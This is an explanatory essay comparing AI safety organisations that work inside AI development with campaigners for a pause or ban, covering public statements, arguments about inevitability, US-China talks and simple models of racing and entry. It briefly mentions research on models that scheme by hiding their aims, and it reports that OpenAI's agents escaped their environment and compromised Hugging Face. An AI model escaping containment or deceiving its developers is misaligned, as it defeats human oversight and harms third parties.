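# AI Safety Organisations That Work Within AI Development Instead of Calling for a Halt

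## Securing AI or stopping it

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People in the field agree on much of the danger but disagree about how to address it. Some organisations work within AI development, where they build, test, secure or try to regulate AI while development continues. Others call for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, through a pause, a moratorium or a ban.

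The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the frontier companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### The shared worry

The simplest danger is misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses an AI system to do something harmful, such as design a biological weapon or break into computers. Misalignment can occur without bad intentions. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this. If a misaligned system is also very capable, people may no longer be able to correct it or switch it off, which the field calls loss of control.

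METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, warns that humanity could lose control of systems "broadly more capable than us" whose goals conflict with human interests. METR adds that this could happen unintentionally, even though most people do not want it. Decision-makers might not see the danger, or some might see it but fail to coordinate. People can respond to this coordination problem either by trying to improve coordination or by preparing for a world without it.

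AI safety experts agree less about the danger than outsiders tend to assume. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned system seizes control because control would help it reach its goals, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. When asked what mistakes the field had made, some said it had supported the leading AI companies, which they thought had fed a race, and others said it had advocated an unhelpful pause. The sample was small and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where some of the field's best-known pessimists work, was available, so the interviews probably understate the support for a halt.

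### Who does what

Anthropic is the clearest example of a frontier company that builds advanced AI as a safety strategy. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, arguing that careful developers should be among those at the frontier, and it has long positioned itself as more safety-minded than the other leading companies, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated aim was for advanced AI to benefit all of humanity.

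Evaluators test models that other people build. METR has mostly measured what AI agents can do. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It prototyped the idea behind what are now called safety frameworks, the published policies in which a company sets out the safeguards it requires at each level of model capability. Apollo Research became known for studying scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. It now promotes embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work inside an AI company with employee-like access and publicly report their findings. Apollo describes its goal as to "secure frontier AI systems", and a campaigner for a halt would be unlikely to use the word "secure".

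Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which conducts research, develops and tests mitigations, and aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest. Security researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, have studied the narrower problem of how companies can stop thieves from obtaining a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up.

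On the other side, PauseAI campaigns for an international pause, Stop AI campaigns for a permanent end to attempts to build superintelligence, and ControlAI lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence. MIRI, in Berkeley, joined this side after working on research. According to Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, its president, Nate Soares, spent about ten years on the alignment problem and then co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, is the main organiser of public statements against the race to build ever more powerful AI. It also publishes a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, as an organisation working within AI development might, but organisations are grouped here by what they mainly ask for.

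### Three public statements

Three short texts show how the split opened. The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that were strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

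The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research, much of which could have come from an organisation working from within. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models. The signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now." The dispute over a pause in March 2023 was therefore largely about timing. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, but no frontier company paused. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed, as Semafor noted in *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023).

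Two months later, people on both sides signed the same statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it on 30 May. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, but not Meta's leaders. The statement proposes no remedy, which is surely why so many people could sign it. Its organisers later explained, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, that they had meant to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the pause letter had called for a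 specific policy.

FLI published the third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It again proposed a remedy, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would proceed "safely and controllably". The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, personally invited the heads of all the US frontier companies to sign, but none did.

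FLI released a poll of Americans on the same day, which Hardin (2026) summarises in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" overstates the second result, because it counts everyone who did not endorse unregulated development as an opponent of the race, including people who may only want regulation.

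Supporters and critics disagreed about whether the text proposed a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that it was not one "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that it gave no detail on how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out such details, and Tegmark argued that legal wording should come after the political will. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, raised a more substantive objection. He said that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a prohibition would probably push companies or countries into developing AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. The company heads may not have signed because a prohibition, unlike an admission of risk, would have cut into their business, or because they shared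 the fear but thought a prohibition was a bad way to address it.

### Two camps, and the people they leave out

Tegmark (2025) concluded from those missing signatures that the field had split into two camps. He made the argument in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's internal debate takes place. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members believe that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B holds that nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark added that a person's employer does not determine their camp. Someone at a leading company had told him they would sign the 2025 statement if not for the professional consequences.

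He also wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, and Camp B binding safety standards like those for medicines. This is now out of date, because by September 2026 OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety requirements and Amodei for government regulation, as Huamani reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs had by then endorsed a slower pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the executive who still held that each company should ensure safety by itself, and none of Meta's leaders had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

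Commenters replying to Tegmark first criticised his framing. One, writing as Raemon, granted that the distinction is real but thought that asking people which side they are on would turn a disagreement about strategy into a group identity. Another cited climate change in the United States, where doubt grew despite mounting evidence because belief had become a sign of group membership. Others disagreed, arguing that if one strategy is going to kill everybody, people shouldn't play down the difference between the strategies to be polite. They added that vague talk of a common cause had let people who want to prevent superintelligence pass as allies of people who want to build it. The two positions are compatible, since Raemon objected mainly to the title and the talk of sides, and the disagreement can be stated plainly without either.

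Raemon also noticed that Camp B groups people who never want superintelligence with people who want to wait until someone can build it safely. Defenders of the grouping replied that both recommend the same thing for now. PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about what should follow a moratorium, but that question arises only once a moratorium is in place.

A more damaging omission is on the other side of the line. One commenter complained that Tegmark had no place for people who try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and accept that "a relatively responsible developer shouldn't unilaterally stop". There is some sign that this combination of views is common. In a LessWrong poll summarised by another commenter, a global pause drew the strongest support of any option and a unilateral pause drew almost none, though only about 30 people voted. A member of PauseAI wrote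 that an Anthropic employee who takes the company's own pessimistic scenario seriously could reasonably sign the 2025 statement and still not want to join a camp.

A commenter called TsviBT said that the middle position was "fake" because people who claim to back both strategies in practice support the race once funding, hiring or influence is at stake. Others named themselves and staff of the large funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) as counterexamples. Open Philanthropy has funded both technical safety work and efforts that might lead to international agreements. TsviBT's charge is too sweeping as a claim about what people believe, but it is fair to test an organisation by what it does with its influence, which is better evidence than the position it announces.

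*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply from the same month, distinguishes plans rather than camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. On this view, the two are not opposed, and extra effort on Plan 1 may be worth more, even to someone with little hope for it, because Plan 2 already receives far more money. The essay gives no figures for the funding claim. A commenter objected that the plans do trade off against each other, because people who expect alignment to be manageable and are not trying to stop the race have a reason to move faster. That seems right for work such as training frontier models, which adds to the race in a way that testing them for dangerous abilities or securing their weights mostly does not.

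### Certain, unpreventable, desirable

Tegmark's Camp A starts from the word "inevitable", which people ordinarily use for three largely unrelated beliefs.

- **Someone will certainly build advanced AI.** This is a prediction about every government and company in the world taken together. A treaty that held would prove it false.
- **No single organisation can prevent it.** This concerns the power of one actor, and it may be true even if a treaty would work. Campaigners for a halt can accept it too. The 2023 letter asked for a pause by "all key actors", which makes little sense if one company's restraint would have been enough.
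- **People ought to build it.** This is a judgement of value, and neither of the predictions implies it. One of the commenters on Tegmark's post summed up their own outlook as "we can't stop, and we can't control it, and this is bad".

Many of the organisations that work within AI development need to believe only that no single organisation can prevent advanced AI. METR writes that AI systems will at some point "probably" be able to do most of what humans can, but its account of its mission does not claim that anyone should build them. The UK institute describes its purpose as informing governments about the risks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which observes that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately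 pacing the frontier of automated AI development. The signatories would have no reason to ask for such tools if they thought the speed of AI was beyond anyone's control.

Frontier companies are more committed to advanced AI than testing organisations such as METR, because they spend their money on building it. That commitment can be conditional. Huamani reports that Microsoft's chairman, Satya Nadella, said in 2026 that AI which does not help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing". Some campaigners for a halt do not reject advanced AI altogether. The 2025 statement sets out the conditions for lifting its own prohibition, and the 2023 letter expresses hope for "a flourishing future with AI". Evidence that governments could stop advanced AI would greatly weaken a company's argument that it should build the technology because somebody certainly will, but would do much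 less to weaken METR's case for testing the models that companies are building in the meantime.

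## Is advanced AI inevitable?

People who say that somebody will certainly build advanced AI usually rely on four claims. The technical claim is that more computing power will keep producing more capable models. The commercial claim is that the rewards are too large for companies to forgo. The strategic claim is that rivals would continue if one country stopped, and in American debates the rival is nearly always China. The political claim is that no government will impose a halt, and the commercial and strategic claims matter mainly as support for it. Advanced AI would not be inevitable if the technical claim were false, or if enough governments imposed a halt together.

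### Computing power

Campaigners for a halt mostly accept the technical claim. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for a global "pause button", and one of its authors works for PauseAI. It reports that the computing power used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, and treats computing power as a key determinant of what a model can do. The claim would be false if developers used far more computing power on a new generation of models that improved little, or if they ran out of chips or electricity. But in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, and within days the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI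 race*.

The same dependence on computing power makes AI easier to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written for MIRI, Barnett and Scher point out that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Governments can track these chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose limits built into the hardware, a global register of who holds it, and controls on its production and export. A training run above a threshold such as 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would trigger closer scrutiny or a stop. They admit that some of the hardware is not ready, and they do not assume the political will exists.

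Their plan also has a technical weakness. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer calculations, so any fixed ceiling goes out of date. They would have an expert panel revise the ceiling, using tests that show when a model matches the previous best with less computing power. If algorithms eventually make large data centres unnecessary, counting chips will no longer stop anyone, and the technical argument for inevitability will be much stronger than it is now.

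### Profit

The commercial claim would be false if companies gave up a large reward because of the danger, or if the law took the reward away. Companies have given up very little so far. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September.

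Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, thinks people overrate economic forces. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives penicillin as an example. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also points out that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

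Penicillin is a poor comparison because hardly anyone in the 1930s knew its value, whereas investors have a fairly good idea of AI's. The vaccine is a closer comparison because a regulator held back research of obvious value for about thirty years. But drug developers already had to satisfy a regulator before testing on people, while AI developers in the United States face no similar requirement before training a model.

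Grace also argues that a machine likely to destroy its maker is worthless to its maker, so no one has an economic incentive to build it, though people might still do so by mistake. This argument applies only to builders who believe in the danger. Grace concedes that they may not, or that they may care more about a success that comes before the harm. The commercial claim therefore describes companies well under present law, but it is a poor guide to what they would do if the law changed.

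### Technologies that people gave up

The best evidence against inevitability comes from history. Grace lists technologies that people seem to have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics despite their economic value, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collected a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas also includes a case from AI, a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" that DARPA, the US military's research agency, cancelled in the early 1990s. A longer, preliminary version of the survey has about 160 candidate cases, though Maas says many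 need much more investigation.

Maas thinks people overlook such cases because weapons that nobody built get little attention, while the failures of arms control are easy to remember. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This warning is fair, but it does not explain why anyone stopped. Maas accepts that governments often dropped a project because it looked unworkable, expensive or redundant, or because officials fought each other. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only a few cases.

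Some of his explanations are also open to doubt. He says early electric cars declined because people saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries seem at least as likely a cause. His list of abandoned technologies also leaves out failed attempts at restraint, so it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. It does refute the claim that restraint never happens, but campaigners for a halt need a stronger result.

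Maas also finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The first two judgements still hold, since companies sell each new model and several of them compete, but public dislike has grown. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that by September 2026 US state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace. Their constituents, however, were complaining about electricity costs, water and noise rather than superintelligence.

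### Edited babies and atomic bombs

Scientists have mostly refrained from heritable gene editing, which alters an embryo's genes so that the changes pass to later generations, even though the main tool, CRISPR, is cheap and widely available. Grace observes that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, though it could make them more competitive and, to her knowledge, they never explicitly agreed to abstain. The best-known exception was in China, where the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

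Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions from Germany, but a group in Paris published anyway. Szilárd and others later arranged a better system, in which journals checked results and recorded who had reached them first but withheld the details. Grace offers this system as a model for AI research. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, still tested a bomb in 1949, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. Even so, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that, by Maas's count, they had started or considered.

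| | Heritable gene editing | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Within reach of one laboratory | Usually needs a state | Very high to train a model, low to copy one |
| **Visibility** | Easy to hide until somebody announces it | Large plants and tests are hard to hide, but spies can steal designs | Large data centres are hard to hide, but algorithms and copied weights are not |
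| **Number of actors** | Very many clinics and laboratories | A few dozen states at most | A handful of companies at the frontier, many more behind them |
| **Military value** | Little | Decisive | High, and hard to separate from civilian uses |

Gene editing shows that restraint can hold even when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and available to many people. But the people who abstained gave up little, since editing embryos has almost no military value and any competitive advantage would take decades. AI offers large, immediate rewards, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison.

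Advanced AI is harder to give up than nuclear weapons in one respect, because it has so many civilian uses. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the American defence think tank CNAS, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicts many overlapping competitions, with a blurred line between civilian and military uses. A government can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up products that its citizens use every day. The paper's other contrast, that AI is software and not hardware, has held up poorly, because only a few companies can afford the hardware to train a frontier model, even though anybody can run a small one.

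If the nuclear case is the best guide, a determined effort could keep the number of builders small and delay the rest, perhaps for decades, but a few would still succeed. That result would be very valuable to people who want more time to make AI safe, but inadequate to those who think a single superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Is it an arms race?

The strategic claim would be false if rivals would stop when others did, or if racing was not worthwhile even when rivals carried on. Grace tests this with simple two-player games in which each player can build or hold back. A player who builds loses one unit. In an arms race, a player who builds alone also takes the other's ten units. In what Grace calls a suicide race, both players lose ten units if either builds. A third game gives each of these outcomes a 50% chance. In the table, the first number in the middle row is the builder's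 result.

| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither builds** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **One builds** | +9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| **Both build** | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other player does, and in the suicide race it never is. In the third game, each player does best by copying the other. If the other player builds, building loses six units and holding back loses ten. If the other player holds back, building loses one unit and holding back loses nothing. If the payoffs stay the same but the chance of disaster changes, building is always the better choice when that chance is below 45% and never when it is above 90%.

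Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. In the game, which treats extinction as no worse than losing the race, those odds make AI an arms race. But at a 7% chance of disaster, two players who are both holding back have no reason to start building if extinction is at least about twelve times as bad as losing, and most people would surely rate it worse than that.

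Grace also built a more elaborate model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety but gets half the benefit of the first side's work. The first side should still put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than winning without safety. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace's friends objected that it might not.

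Grace admits that the numbers are invented and the models flawed. The models also leave out the third and fourth competitors that a real race would have. They still make it hard to argue directly from "our rivals are building it" to "we must build it faster", because whether to race depends on the size of the danger and on what the rivals would do if somebody proposed to stop.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

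The Trump administration makes the strategic claim with very little qualification. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he went further: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

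Bessent's statement could mean that China would continue developing AI if the United States paused alone, or that China would refuse a joint pause. There is good evidence for the first. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and called for its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A government looking for a chance to slow down would be very unlikely to answer that way.

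Beijing and, within limits, Washington have been more willing to talk about safety. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that by 16 September Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, although the administration had flatly rejected the companies' calls to slow down. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, as the same outlet noted in *US Treasury Secretary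 Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

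Xi's words deserve limited weight, because he gave up little by saying them and a country that is trying to catch up has an interest in rules that bind the country in the lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China just before the meeting, and that the dispute remained unresolved. Still, nothing reported from the September or November meetings suggests that either side proposed a joint pause with checks on both countries. Nobody outside the two governments can know how Beijing would answer such a proposal, and Bessent's confidence about it is mostly an assumption.

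Grace argued in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. By the same reasoning, the United States could make the offer if China is continuing because of the United States. He Jiankui's imprisonment shows that Chinese authorities can enforce restraint at home, at least when little of military value is at stake.

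### Whether governments could impose a halt

The political claim would be false if the United States and China agreed to a halt that each could verify, or if one of them imposed a halt and persuaded the other to follow. Neither has happened, but Barnett and Scher do not believe that light regulation can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces and economies. More government control could lead to a halt, but it could equally lead to a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI itself. In another of their scenarios, countries keep AI development slow without needing a treaty by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, though Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

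They favour an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if governments decide to. They accept that there may be no consensus for a halt yet, but argue that people who disagree about a halt should still want the ability to impose one. This seems the right response to the political claim, because if governments cannot verify a halt, their unwillingness to impose one is weak evidence of what they would do if they could verify it.

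Opinion among people who work on AI has already changed considerably. In 2022 Grace complained that people worried about extinction dismissed the idea of slowing AI. In her caricature, they spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people. By September 2026 the heads of three frontier companies were calling for a slowdown.

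Grace still disagrees with many people around her, but about different things. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), she wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and compares people who fear it would to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She does not think involving the public is very dangerous, whereas others believe that public opinion, once roused, might lead to anything.

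People who worry that a halt might go too far or last too long must think that a halt is possible. Some of the opposition to Grace's view is therefore about whether a halt is desirable, and evidence that governments could impose one would not remove it. Her own examples from 2022 partly support the worry that a halt would last too long. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about thirty years, and she listed nuclear energy as still held back. However, researchers who paused work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, in the 1970s soon resumed it under guidelines agreed at a conference at Asilomar in California. Grace can reply that avoiding extinction is worth a delay of decades, but this depends on how likely extinction is.

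### A prophecy that fulfils itself

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of an AI race and of describing AI development as one. Both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, so the two researchers looked for descriptions that would promote cooperation. Chatham House (2023), a British policy institute, likewise listed the idea of a race among states as one of four assumptions in AI policy that should be challenged.

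Critics of inevitability also argue that believing in it can help make it true. If two governments each believe that the other will never stop, neither has much reason to propose a pause, pay for ways to verify one or take the other's offers seriously. The race then continues, and each government concludes that it was right. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster, two rational players may both hold back or both build, depending only on what each expects of the other. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who make a similar point about technology in general. Even if technology does not drive history, they write, the belief of influential people that it does has "real consequences".

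Expectations about a rival can also be wrong. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued.

AI companies profit when people believe that nobody can stop AI, and the belief that China will not pause is useful to officials who want the United States to lead. Defenders of the forecast can reply that these interests are a good reason to check the companies' and officials' evidence, but do not make them wrong. They can also reply that a self-fulfilling forecast still comes true. If expectations keep the race going, a small organisation has to plan for it.

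The objection counts more against people and organisations with more influence. If METR assumes that companies will keep building advanced AI, its assumption doesn't make that noticeably more likely. A Treasury Secretary who says a pause is impossible helps make it impossible, and the head of a frontier company has influence much closer to a Treasury Secretary's than to METR's.

### How much of the premise holds

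The technical claim is strong, and so is the commercial claim as long as the law doesn't change. The strategic claim is strong against an American pause that China does not join, but it is largely an assumption against a joint pause. The political claim describes the governments of 2026 accurately. Assuming it will also hold for every later government is risky, given how much opinion has moved in four years.

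Advanced AI is likely to be built unless governments act together to prevent it, so it is not inevitable. That likelihood is enough for organisations whose case for working within AI development requires only that they cannot prevent advanced AI alone. The largest companies and the US government are less justified in using this argument, because their own decisions help determine whether advanced AI is built.

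## From "someone will build it" to taking part

Even if somebody will certainly build advanced AI, a person who fears it could campaign against it, test other people's models, prepare for the consequences or have nothing to do with it. Camp A in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* concludes that it had better build the technology first, but that conclusion needs reasons beyond the expectation that somebody will build it.

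The replaceability argument is a modest way to get from "someone will build it" to taking part. It holds that taking part does no extra harm, because someone else would do the same work anyway. At most, this excuses taking part, since work that changes nothing does no good either. An organisation that builds AI for the sake of safety has to make the stronger claim that the outcome will be better with it than without it. For that to be true, the organisation must be more careful than whoever it displaces, must not speed the others up much, and must be able to stay careful while competing with them.

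### A model of entry

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on these premises. If a careful company stays out, somebody else builds advanced AI first, with a risk *r* of catastrophe. If the company enters, it has a chance *s* of building first, and its own risk is *c*. Its entry also raises the others' risk by *d*, perhaps because they hurry. The overall risk after entry is

*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × (*r* + *d*)

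which is lower than *r* only if

*s*(*r* − *c*) > (1 − *s*)*d*

The left side is the chance that the careful company wins, multiplied by how much safer it is. The right side is the chance that it loses, multiplied by the danger it has added.

If *r* = 20%, *c* = 10% and *s* = 25%, and entry has no effect on the others, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. The company's risk is half that of its rivals, but its entry removes only an eighth of the overall risk because a rival wins three times out of four. Entry raises the overall risk once *d* passes about 3.3 percentage points. The next table keeps *r* and *c* the same and varies the company's chance of winning.

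| Chance of building first (*s*) | Overall risk if the others are unaffected | Entry does harm once *d* passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 17.5% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 15% | 10 points |
| 75% | 12.5% | 30 points |

A company that is likely to win can do a lot of good even if it makes its rivals hurry, but one that is unlikely to win can hurry them very little before it does more harm than good. This gives a careful company a reason to try to lead. But the obvious ways to lead, such as raising more money and releasing better models, are also the most likely to make rivals hurry, so a company's chance of winning and the pressure it puts on rivals probably rise together.

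Competition may also raise the company's own risk, *c*. If *s* is 25% and *d* is 2 points, the company has to keep *c* below 14% to do any good. It could therefore do harm while still being noticeably safer than its rivals.

Nobody can measure *r*, *c* or *d*, though observers can make an informed guess about *s* because they can see roughly who is ahead. Estimates of *r* vary widely. The survey that Grace cites had a median of 5–10%, whereas Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the odds of things going well were roughly 50/50 if humanity stayed reckless. The break-even point depends on the gap between *r* and *c*, which cannot exceed *r*. If *r* is 5%, even a perfectly safe entrant with a 25% chance of winning does harm once *d* passes 1.7 percentage points.

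The hardest input to estimate is *d*, because measuring it would mean comparing the real world with one in which the company never existed. It might be negative, if the entrant's safety research or example makes the others safer. A comment in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, an online forum thread, offers a reason to hope so. It says the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities, so a company adding similar amounts to both would speed up safety far more than capabilities. The comment gives no source for either figure. The ratio is also a poor guide, because a field can grow tenfold from a tiny base and still not produce methods that work in time.

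The model compares entering with doing nothing, but the founders could have put the same effort into something else. Any chance of a halt is already part of *r*, and if entry makes a halt less likely, the loss counts towards *d*.

Leaving is a different decision from entering. Once a company has drawn its rivals into a faster race, they may not slow down if it leaves, so most of the harm in *d* may be permanent. If so, the company should stay as long as it is safer than the others, even if it should never have started. Someone can therefore think both that founding a frontier company was a mistake and that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop while its rivals continue.

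### How careful can a competitor be?

The entry model assumes a value for *c*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would choose to be. Unlike the players in Grace's games, who can choose whether to build, every team in the paper's model builds and chooses only how many precautions to take.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

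A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

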